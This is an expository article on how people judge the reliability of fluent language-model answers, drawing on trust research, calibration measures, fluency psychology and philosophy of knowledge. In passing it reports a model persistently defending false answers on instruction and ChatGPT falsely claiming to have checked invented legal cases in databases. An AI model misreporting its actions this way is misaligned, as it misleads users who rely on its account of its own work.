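# How users judge the reliability of fluent language-model output

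## What it means to judge an answer's reliability

People often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well, which makes the answers hard for them to check. For example, a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit might ask a chatbot whether the law allows this and get four tidy paragraphs with a deadline in days, the name of a statute and a draft letter. Whether the tenant sends the letter, looks for a second source or lets the matter go depends on how likely they think the answer is to be right. A tenant who has never read a housing statute can't judge that from the law, so they rely on how well the answer reads, how sure it sounds, how long it is and what they already think of AI. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how people make these judgments and how accurate the judgments are.

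The tenant's answer would probably read just as well if the deadline in it were wrong. A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) points out that this objective rewards coherence and plausibility over truth. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination, and its grammar and tone may not reveal the error. Fluency is how smooth, well formed and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true.

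Later stages of training push models towards correct answers, and current models are often right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions of physics, logic and probability with a human or AI adviser whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. When the assigned answer was true, OpenAI's GPT-5 made a false statement in 4.8% of conversations, compared with 35% for human advisers. This setting was easy for the model because it had been given the right answer. But GPT-5 also defended false answers when instructed to, and in 702 conversations it never conceded the point. The answer the tenant gets may well be correct, but it would sound much the same if it were wrong.

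### Trust, reliance and reliability

A source's reliability is how often its answers of a given kind are correct. A chatbot may be very reliable on arithmetic but less reliable on one city's housing rules. Trust is a person's stated or felt readiness to depend on the source. Reliance is what the person then does with the source's advice, and researchers usually measure it by whether the person adopts that advice.

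The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, which shape behaviour. Trust therefore influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but so do workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the system and people's confidence in their own ability. A tenant who thinks little of chatbots but has no lawyer and a deadline on Friday may still send a letter that one drafted. Another may trust the chatbot but ignore its advice because they are surer of what a friend told them.

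Checking is another reason the two measures can differ. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Someone who distrusts an answer, checks it, finds it sound and uses it will score low on the questionnaire, but the answer will still count as adopted.

That count is also flawed, because if the tenant already believed the landlord was in the wrong and the chatbot agrees, their final agreement doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 20 of which addressed this by asking for a decision both before and after the advice. Some researchers then look only at cases where the first decision and the advice differed, and check whether people switched when the advice was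 right and kept their decision when it was wrong.

Over-reliance can mean adopting wrong advice or adopting advice more often than its reliability warrants, and a person can do the first without doing the second. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of a tenant's 100 questions correctly, and the tenant has no way of telling which five answers are wrong. Using all 100 answers is sensible, even though five are wrong. A researcher who scores each decision separately will record five cases of over-reliance, although the tenant's overall level of trust is about right. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. A tenant who rejected all 100 answers to avoid the five wrong ones would make that error 95 times.

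Studies find a weak to moderate correlation between people's trust in a system and their reliance on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the correlation was on average quite low. When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a higher correlation, 0.425, between scores on a trust questionnaire and following the AI's recommendation, which means the scores account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they distrusted AI because of its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. The study attributes this largely to students finding it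 socially easier to ask a chatbot than a human expert.

The largest gap between rated reliability and behaviour comes from an experiment by Jones and colleagues. Participants whose assistant had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and who had seen the correct answer each time, rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed it on 61% of final questions. Those were the questions they had initially been least sure about, which fits Lee and See's point about self-confidence. Elsewhere in the series, ratings mostly tracked behaviour. Trust questionnaires seem to show fairly well which groups will rely more on an assistant, but they are poor at predicting what one person will do with one answer. Low trust in a survey is therefore weak evidence that people don't use the answers.

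### Calibration and discrimination

To test whether trust tracks reliability, researchers need to measure both numerically. Suppose the tenant asks the chatbot ten questions and gives each answer a confidence, the percentage chance they think it has of being right. A housing lawyer then marks the answers. All the figures are invented.

| Tenant's confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
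|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| All ten (mean 70%) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% |

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The simplest check subtracts the share correct from the mean confidence: 70 − 70 = 0, apparently perfect. But the tenant was ten points too sure of the first five answers and ten points not sure enough of the rest, and the errors cancelled. Expected calibration error prevents the cancelling. It groups the answers by confidence, takes the size of the gap in each group while ignoring its direction, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers:

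(5/10) × |90 − 80| + (5/10) × |50 − 60| = 10 percentage points.

A perfectly calibrated person scores zero. With real data, researchers usually group confidence levels into bands, and the score depends somewhat on the bands they choose. A real study would need far more than five answers per group.

Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and it is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. If the tenant uses only answers above a confidence cut-off and lowers that cut-off step by step, the curve plots the share of correct answers they accept at each step against the share of wrong answers they accept. With a cut-off between 50% and 90%, they accept four of the seven correct answers and one of the three wrong ones, and with a cut-off below 50% they accept all ten.

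The area under that curve (AUC) is the probability that the tenant gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 7 × 3 = 21 possible pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in eight of them, the wrong answer does in three, and ten are ties. The AUC is therefore (8 + 5) / 21, or about 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.

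A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If 70% of the ten answers are correct, a neighbour who gives every answer 70% has an expected calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.5. The neighbour knows how often the chatbot is right in general but has no idea which answers to reject. A friend who gives 95% to each correct answer and 90% to each wrong one has a perfect AUC of 1. But the friend's mean confidence is 93.5%, and the expected calibration error, grouping by the exact percentages, is 30.5 points. The friend ranks every wrong answer below every correct one, but would probably still act on the wrong ones because 90% is such high confidence.

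Discrimination lets a user be selective about which answers to keep, but when it is weak, the user also discards many correct ones. If the tenant keeps only the answers they rated at 90%, the error rate falls from 30% to 20%, but they lose three of the seven correct answers. The same trade-off arises when software uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to show. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects AUC values for such confidence signals and finds most of them between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In its simulation, with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

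The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column for psychology teachers, notes that a model's internal probabilities match its accuracy better than the percentages it states when asked, but that an ordinary reply does not show them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues applied both measures to people's confidence in a model's answers and to the model's internal confidence in the same answers. The difference between the two confidences is the calibration gap, and its size depends on the wording of the answer.

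### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Even without knowing any law, the tenant can notice how easy the answer is to take in. Psychologists call this feeling processing fluency, which *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) defines as the subjective experience of ease in processing something. It differs from fluency as defined above, which is a property of the text. Well-formed prose tends to produce the feeling, but so do strong colour contrast and familiar phrases.

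Repetition produces it too, which leads to the illusory truth effect, where people judge a statement more likely to be true if they have met it before. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1977 demonstration by Hasher and colleagues. Participants heard forty statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false (that the People's Republic of China dates from 1947), and rated the truth of each from 1 to 7. In a later session they heard twenty of these statements mixed with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated ones higher. Memory explains only part of this. Someone who recalls hearing a claim may count that in its favour, but the effect also appears for statements that people don't recognise. In 1992 Begg and colleagues told participants that everything one speaker said was false, but the participants later judged that speaker's statements true more often than new ones.

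If ease is responsible, making a statement easier to see should make it seem truer even without repetition. Reber and Schwarz tested this in 1999, in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in clearly visible blue or red and others in paler green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the clearly visible statements true more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation, compared with roughly 0.5 for repetition across 70 studies. Rhyme has a similar effect, as people find "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than the same thought ending in "flock conjointly". Alter and Oppenheimer reviewed many such findings in 2009, in *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation*, and argued that ease from very different sources affects judgment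 in much the same way.

Judging statements by how easy they are to process can be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to work out when it would produce true beliefs more often than chance. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. The chance that an easy, familiar statement is true is then the share of true statements among those the person has met, so ease is evidence of truth as long as people meet more true statements than false ones. In their example, 90% of familiar statements are true, and a person accepts 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. That person is right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time.

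This defence is weaker than it looks, because someone who called every one of those statements true would be right 90% of the time. If true and false statements are equally easy to process, ease has an AUC of exactly 0.5 among them. It separates them no better than chance, and the accuracy comes entirely from the high share of truths. Ease could help pick out the true statements only if it were greater for truths than for falsehoods. Reber and Unkelbach allow that it might be, since false claims may fit less well with what a person already knows, but they had no evidence of it.

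With human writers, there is some reason to expect clear prose to reflect knowledge. Writing four clear paragraphs on deposit law, with the terms used correctly, normally takes some study, and people who have not done it tend to show it in their writing. In conversations that Jones and colleagues recorded, one human adviser defended a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5's slips were mostly wrong details in sound arguments. For example, it said that Everest would be about 0.15 millimetres high on an Earth shrunk to a 57-millimetre billiard ball, when the correct figure is around 0.04. Most readers can catch the adviser's mistake, but catching GPT-5's takes a calculation. Ease of reading is therefore a useful cue for choosing between writers whose prose gets worse when they know less, but a poor one for telling a single model's right answers from its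 wrong ones. A reader who believes everything a highly reliable model writes will still mostly be right, but because of the model's accuracy rather than their own judgment.

People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. Unkelbach showed in 2007 that after training in which every easy-to-read statement was false, participants judged hard-to-read statements true more often. However, they knew which training statements were true, while nobody tells the tenant which answers are true. Other experiments found that ease of reading affects judgments most when it is unexpected, so polish may have less influence on readers who expect it from chatbots. This is a guess, because these studies used single trivia statements and no chatbots.

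Oliveira and colleagues studied a situation closer to the tenant's. Their evaluators rated answers from several models over three rounds. They often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. But both the tasks and the rating forms changed each round, so it is hard to tell what caused this shift.

Fluent replies can also lead people to credit a program with understanding, which is different from believing what it says. Over-ascription of understanding means crediting a system with a better grasp of a subject than its performance supports, and reports of it are about as old as chatbots. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and fitted the rest into a template, so that "I am" followed by any words could come back as "How long have you been" followed by the same words.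 He gave it the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming to know nothing about boats. Users attributed "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability" to the program. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, added that an odd reply may even raise people's opinion of their conversation partner, because they invent a cleverer interpretation of it, but that this impression collapses when they have to make too many excuses. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a teaching slide on his 1976 book, he was shocked that people wanted private conversations with so simple a program and believed it had solved the problem of understanding language. These are one inventor's observations, with no counts and no comparison group. Current models do far more than fill templates, so crediting them with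 some understanding may be correct. How much is correct depends partly on whether a question calls for facts, skill or first-hand experience.

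## What a fluent answer can show about three kinds of knowledge

Suppose the tenant asks the chatbot how many days a landlord has to return a deposit, how to argue a case in front of a judge, and what an eviction feels like. The replies may read equally well, but the questions call for different kinds of knowledge. Knowing the deadline is propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. Arguing well in court takes practical knowledge, which is knowing how to do something. Knowing what an eviction feels like is experiential knowledge, which people get by going through one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* opens with a similar list from introductory philosophy courses: facts, know-how, and acquaintance, as people know their mothers, friends and pets.

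A page of writing is evidence that its author knows a subject only if people who know the subject are more likely to write such a page than people who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people who know deposit law could write a tidy page about it, and 10% of people who don't know it could too. Reading a tidy page would then multiply the odds that its author knows the law by eight. If a model writes just as tidily when it has the law wrong, the multiplier is one, and a tenant can't use the tidiness to judge whether the model has the law right.

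A sentence can state a whole fact. If the chatbot correctly writes that the landlord has 21 days, the tenant now has that fact, regardless of what the model knows. But even a true and complete description of a skill or experience may leave something out.

### Describing a skill and having it

The best-known argument that a skill is more than a set of facts comes from Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Ryle imagines a clever chess player teaching a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent could memorize and recite them all yet still play badly, because he might not think of the right maxim at the right moment or see how it applies to the position.

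Ryle argues that giving the opponent one more fact, about when and how to apply the maxim, wouldn't solve the problem. People can apply that fact well or badly too, so they would need yet another fact about applying it, and so on without end. He illustrates the regress with a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts and recites it but still can't see that the conclusion follows. More premises of this sort won't help, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw the inference. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued more generally that if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering some proposition, nobody could ever begin.

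The regress depends on the assumption that people have to contemplate a fact to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Carl Ginet's 1975 objection that someone leaving a room knows that turning the doorknob opens the door, and uses that knowledge automatically, without putting it into words. If people can use facts this way, the regress never starts. Some of Ryle's defenders answer that people can bring the right fact to bear on a situation intelligently or stupidly, even when they do it without thinking, and that this starts the regress again.

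Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows to be a way for her to ride one. Part of their case is that "Hannah knows how to ride" has the same grammatical form as "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle" and "Hannah knows when to brake", which report that she knows certain facts.

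People can know such facts and still lack the skill. Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows that this is a way to swim, but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner has to know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, in the way that guides a swimmer's movements. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem, and other critics suspect that it is just know-how under another name. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, argues that there only seems to be a problem because factual knowledge is wrongly pictured as something people contemplate but never act on.

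Someone reading a chatbot's answer doesn't need to settle this dispute. Both sides agree that the chess player who recites maxims and the beginner at the poolside lack the relevant skill, though both could write a good paragraph about it. A correct description of a skill is therefore weak evidence that the writer has it.

A chatbot's description of how to do something may still be good even if the chatbot can't do it. Stanley and Williamson mention ski instructors who know how to do a stunt that they can't do themselves, and a coach's advice can work even if the coach could never follow it. Likewise, a chatbot could give a tenant excellent advice on doing well in court, although no chatbot has appeared in one. The advice is good if people who follow it do better, and fluent prose doesn't show whether they do. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that people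 have long treated a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding. Researchers have begun to test whether models that explain a task well can also carry it out.

Sometimes, however, writing the text is itself an exercise of the skill in question. Ryle treated reasoning as something people do, with or without skill. He held that people show they know the rules of inference by making valid inferences and catching fallacies, and that reciting the formulas shows very little. A written proof is made of inferences, so a valid one displays skill at proving, just as a working program displays skill at programming. One success could be luck or copying, but current models write working programs and valid proofs for many problems that are new to them. By Ryle's standard, that is practical knowledge regardless of what happens inside the model.

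This only helps readers who can tell a good performance from a bad one. To someone who doesn't know mathematics, an invalid proof looks much like a valid one. Software can do some of the checking, by running the program or by verifying each step of the proof regardless of what produced it. Shanahan (2022) wrote in *Talking About Large Language Models* that the only way to fully trust arguments from a bare language model would be to reverse-engineer it and find a mechanism that was faithful to logic. That standard is too strict for a proof that a computer can check. The draft letter to the landlord is also a performance, and a housing lawyer could judge it, but no software can yet certify that it is good.

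### Reporting an experience and having had it

Bertrand Russell's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* (1911) distinguishes two ways of knowing a thing. People are acquainted with something when they are directly aware of it, without inferring it from anything else, as when they see a patch of colour. They know something by description when they know that exactly one thing fits certain words. Only Bismarck was acquainted with Bismarck's mind, while everyone else knows him by descriptions such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire". Russell valued description because it takes people beyond their own experience, but he also held that people can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with everything it is made of. If he was right, a model that has processed only text lacks the acquaintance it would need to understand its own descriptions. Philosophers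 still dispute the principle. Many current models also process images and sound, but whether this amounts to acquaintance is just as contentious.

Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) describes Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only studied the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white monitor. Jackson thought it obvious that when she leaves and sees colours for herself, she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later gave up that conclusion, but the story is useful without it. Mary could have written a faultless encyclopedia article on red before she left the room, and nobody could have told from it that she had never seen the colour. Her inexperience would not have mattered to a reader who wanted to know about wavelengths or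 the words people use for red.

In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), David Lewis denied that Mary learns a new fact. He argued that she gains the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. Even if there were non-physical facts, he pointed out, lessons about them would leave her just as ignorant of what red looks like, which suggests that she didn't lack information. If Lewis is right, experiential knowledge is a form of practical knowledge, and reading about red doesn't teach what it looks like for the same reason that reading about swimming doesn't teach someone to swim. His answer is hard to reconcile with Stanley and Williamson's view, because if abilities of this kind are knowledge of facts, Mary does learn a fact when she gains them. On either view, readers can't tell from her articles whether she has left the room.

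L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) examines how the missing knowledge affects a person who has to make a decision. In standard decision theory, people work out the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Someone deciding whether to have a first child might find good estimates of the probabilities. But Paul argues that if the value depends on what being a parent will be like for them, they can't work it out, because they can't know what it will be like until they are parents. Having the child may also change what they care about, and so how they value the outcome. Other parents can describe their own lives, but someone can't learn from this what their own life as a parent will be like. Paul suggests that people could choose instead based on whether they want to discover that new life.

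A chatbot can help someone deciding whether to have children by reporting how many parents say they are glad they did, which is a fact, and by summarising what thousands of them have written. It can't add first-hand experience of its own. When a neighbour says that her eviction was humiliating, she gives some evidence that she was evicted and felt humiliated, whereas the same sentence from a model is evidence about what people tend to write. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, give an example from critics of these models, who point out that a model can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt one. Whether people are worse off with second-hand reports depends on what they want them for, and researchers have started to compare AI and human advice on matters of feeling and taste.

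### What models can be said to know

Shanahan urges caution about saying that a language model "knows" something. He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda, and Bob answering that he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple chatbot, and gets the same answer. Bob understands that a person is asking and means to inform her. He could also check his answer by looking at a map, asking someone or thinking it through. The language model at the core of BOT calculates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" probably follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is, just as nobody learns a fact about stars by learning that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle". He accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but people who say that Wikipedia "knew"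 something are speaking figuratively.

Shanahan limits this argument to the bare model and simple systems built on it. He thinks a system can have beliefs only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world, and he allows that talk of belief is more compelling for a system that consults outside sources. Many assistants now search the web and run code, so they come closer to this condition than BOT did. But access to evidence doesn't ensure that models revise well. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were confident and accurate when given correct evidence for an answer, but inconsistent when the evidence conflicted.

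It is also unclear how much Shanahan's reminder that a model predicts tokens helps someone judge a particular answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) considers a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing case. To decide whether to trust the output, the doctor needs a view of what the model has and hasn't grasped. The reminder can't help the doctor tell the model's best answer from its worst, because the model predicts tokens in both cases.

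In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with a kind of knowledge they call "instrumental", which a system has because it can give relevant and mostly true answers across a wide range of tasks. People normally also have "worldly knowledge", which rests on a world model, an internal representation that preserves the causal structure of real things. Someone who knows that a ball on a box is easier to balance than a box on a ball can draw on a sense of how objects move and fall. When Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times which is easier to balance, it answered correctly every time. They then asked about a sphere and a cube instead, and it answered wrongly eight times out of ten.

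One pair of prompts to a model from 2023 is weak evidence, and newer models may well answer both correctly. But the example shows why the distinction matters to users. Someone who saw only the first answer would reasonably expect the second to be right too, because a person would treat the two prompts as the same question. If a model is comparing how often phrases occur together, a correct answer about balls and boxes is a much poorer guide to whether it will be right about spheres and cubes.

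Text can teach a model something about the structure of a world, at least a small one. Yildirim and Paul describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on written move lists from random games of the board game Othello. They gave the model no rules and no picture of the board. Yet researchers could read the state of the whole board from the model's internal activity, and when Li's group changed the board state represented there, the predicted moves changed to match. This took more than a million training examples for a board of 64 squares. Results for ordinary language were weaker. In one study, the similarities between colour words inside language models correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive between colours, although people write about colour all the time. Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better, and suggested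 that models learn about the world only in as much detail as their training tasks demand.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes that models have "tacit knowledge", a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. It lies between a rule that somebody has written into a system and behaviour that merely happens to fit a rule. Davies set three conditions for it. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. A single internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that concern the same fact, such as the questions of where the Eiffel Tower stands and which city to visit to see it. Those inputs must also share some property that sends them to that mechanism. Davies thought neural networks failed the last condition because they represent the same word slightly differently in each context. Budding replies that similar inputs need only get similar representations, which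 they do in language models.

Her main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited individual facts inside a model called GPT-J. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to another city, the model usually gave the new location when the researchers rephrased the question, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. If the model had memorised its sentences one by one, changing one would not have changed its answers to rephrased questions. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to related questions, and others altered unrelated facts. A later study by Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. GPT-J is also an early model.

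The same experiment shows a limit of tacit knowledge that matters to users. After a successful edit, the model was consistent about a falsehood in much the same way it had been about the truth. A shared mechanism makes a model's answers agree with one another, but whether they are true depends on what the model learned in training. A tenant who asks the same question in three different ways and gets "21 days" each time has learned that the answer is stable, but it may still be wrong.

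Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as understanding. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, reported by Mitchell and Krakauer, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer also explain why test scores haven't settled the question. BERT, an early Google model, came close to human performance at picking which of two statements fitted an argument. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" often indicated the right answer, and when they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether much larger systems of correlations might count as a new, non-human form of understanding.

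*Understanding Understanding* (2024) takes a more practical approach and defines understanding a subject as being able to answer the questions within it, sometimes with "I don't know". Nobody can ask all of those questions, so a handful of good answers is only a sample. This definition may be the most useful one for someone deciding what to rely on. Understanding matters to the tenant mainly because a system that understands deposit law is more likely to get the next question about it right.

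### Judging a source without knowing its subject

People often have to decide whether to believe a stranger on a subject they know little about. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) examines five methods they use to judge claims they find online and argues that none of them works for chatbots, except for half of one.

Judging by style is the method closest to judging by fluency. Magnus borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between "interactional" expertise (command of a field's language) and "contributory" expertise (the ability to do the work). In people, the two usually go together to some extent. A model acquires the language directly, so its prose has an expert's style whether or not the content is right. This lowers the multiplier in the earlier arithmetic from eight towards one.

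People also rely on a source's authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have any, because it produces text without concern for whether it is true, which is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt meant by the technical term "bullshit". In Magnus's view, a chatbot models what people say but has no independent connection to the things they are talking about. His example is two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. The reply stated that ChatGPT had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of doing. Magnus also answers the objection that a model can contain an internal Othello board. He says the program in that experiment was trained only on Othello games, whereas a chatbot's picture of the game would be one small part of its picture of everything people have written,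 including the history of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play.

Readers can also judge whether a claim is plausible in itself, and Magnus grants that this lets them at least reject nonsense. When he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a little-known idea in the philosophy of science, one answer was that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that Popper and Lewis don't match the thesis's name. Accepting a plausible claim is riskier. People usually signal when they are guessing, but Magnus argues that a chatbot's signs of doubt or confidence have no connection to its claims.

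A more demanding method is to test a source on questions one can already answer and, if it does well, trust it on others. ChatGPT gave Magnus a fairly good account of a well-known argument closely related to the thesis, then several paragraphs on the thesis itself that were often terrible. The test works for human experts because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. Magnus sees no reason to expect a chatbot's accuracy to extend past the test questions in the same way. Last, people can consult several sources and believe what the sources agree on. Magnus thinks that asking the same chatbot again, or another one, adds little, and that anyone who also plans to consult traditional sources could skip the chatbot.

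Magnus's point about style holds up best, because it doesn't depend on how often chatbots are wrong. His other points hold up less consistently. His examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, and an assistant that searches a legal database can check whether a case exists. A chatbot can also be worth consulting alongside other sources, since one that names the right statute saves the tenant most of the search, and the tenant then only has to read the statute. His point about testing a source on familiar questions depends on how well a model's success on one topic predicts its success on the next. Researchers can measure this, and there is no reason to expect the same result for every model. Magnus says that his survey doesn't prove that chatbots can't be trusted, but he asks people to have a reason for trusting them that they can explain.

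### Plausibility in place of truth

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which the plausibility of language replaces evaluating whether a claim is true, so that users feel they know something "without the labor of judgment". A search engine returns documents for people to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer that doesn't show the disagreements among its sources.

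They trace this to seven differences between human and machine judgment, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and values. Models start from text, for instance, rather than from perception and social life as people do. People can also notice that they don't know something and hold back, while models, on this account, "lack metacognition entirely" and have to produce an answer. They also claim that epistemia persists even when a system is accurate and well calibrated, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation.

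Some of these differences are overstated. The claim about metacognition conflicts with measurements collected in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, which show that models' confidence signals mostly separated right from wrong factual answers clearly better than chance. It is harder to say whether these signals amount to beliefs held with more or less confidence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that none of the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence is known to track such a state, if it has one. But a signal can help catch errors without being a belief. The Othello and fact-editing experiments also make it hard to argue that models register only which words go together.

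Quattrociocchi also describes epistemia in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The 2025 paper calls it "an architectural phenomenon" and denies that it is a psychological quirk. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body, and he calls epistemia a flaw in how people interpret models, in which they mistake plausible language for truth. If epistemia is a reader's mistake, experiments can measure how often people make it and whether anything reduces it. But no experiment on readers could count against it if it follows from the architecture whatever the reader does.

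The article also describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. The models' ratings were often similar to people's, but the models based their justifications on patterns in language, while people cited outside facts and past events. A model's justification is also generated text and may not show how the model reached its rating, so this difference is limited evidence of how models judge credibility.

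Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think it rests on an unfair comparison. It compares a person who has a body, colleagues, institutions and a reputation to lose with a model stripped of its search tools, its users and the organisations that deploy it. People reason badly on their own too, and much of their reliability comes from written records, replication and review by others. Telescopes and databases contribute to knowledge without seeing or remembering anything, because people have worked out how to use them and catch their errors. Cabitza and Colombo therefore ask which task people have handed over and who checks the result, without crediting models with understanding.

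### Whether a good track record is enough

The telescope suggests a more direct answer to both Magnus and Quattrociocchi. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs, a view known as reliabilism. People form justified beliefs by looking at things without knowing how eyes work, and by reading a thermometer even though it has no understanding of heat. Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. If a chatbot's answers on deposit law are true 95% of the time, a reliabilist can call the beliefs people form from them justified, including the few that are false.

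The reply works well against the claim that epistemia persists when answers are accurate. Most people hold most of their beliefs without evaluating the evidence. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of students, who inherit knowledge from textbooks by trusting the people who tested it. It also argues that knowledge grows only because some people apply stricter standards and examine the reasons. That is a good argument for a society to keep such people, but it doesn't require every tenant to do the same.

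Magnus anticipates an appeal to reliability and answers that chatbots have no single rate of truth. The rate differs between chatbots, changes when companies update them, and depends on the topic and wording of the question. Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types at once, and those types may differ in reliability. Suppose that one in ten housing questions concerns a city's own rules, and that a chatbot answers 60% of those correctly and 99% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 99%, or about 95%. A tenant asking about a city rule is using a process that is 95% reliable under one description and 60% reliable under another, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which figure counts.

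This makes a track record harder to use but not meaningless, as with doctors and newspapers, which are also better on some subjects than others. It makes sense to judge a model by its record in the narrowest category with enough checked answers, and to start a new record after a major update. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) tries to rate the support for a single recommendation when nobody knows the right answer. It uses tests of the model's behaviour to sort recommendations into four groups: those with no support in the user's situation, those that hold only in some more specific versions of it, those that hold throughout it and those that hold beyond it. This could expose advice that depends on details the user never mentioned. However, it has the same weakness as asking a question three ways, because a model can be consistently wrong.

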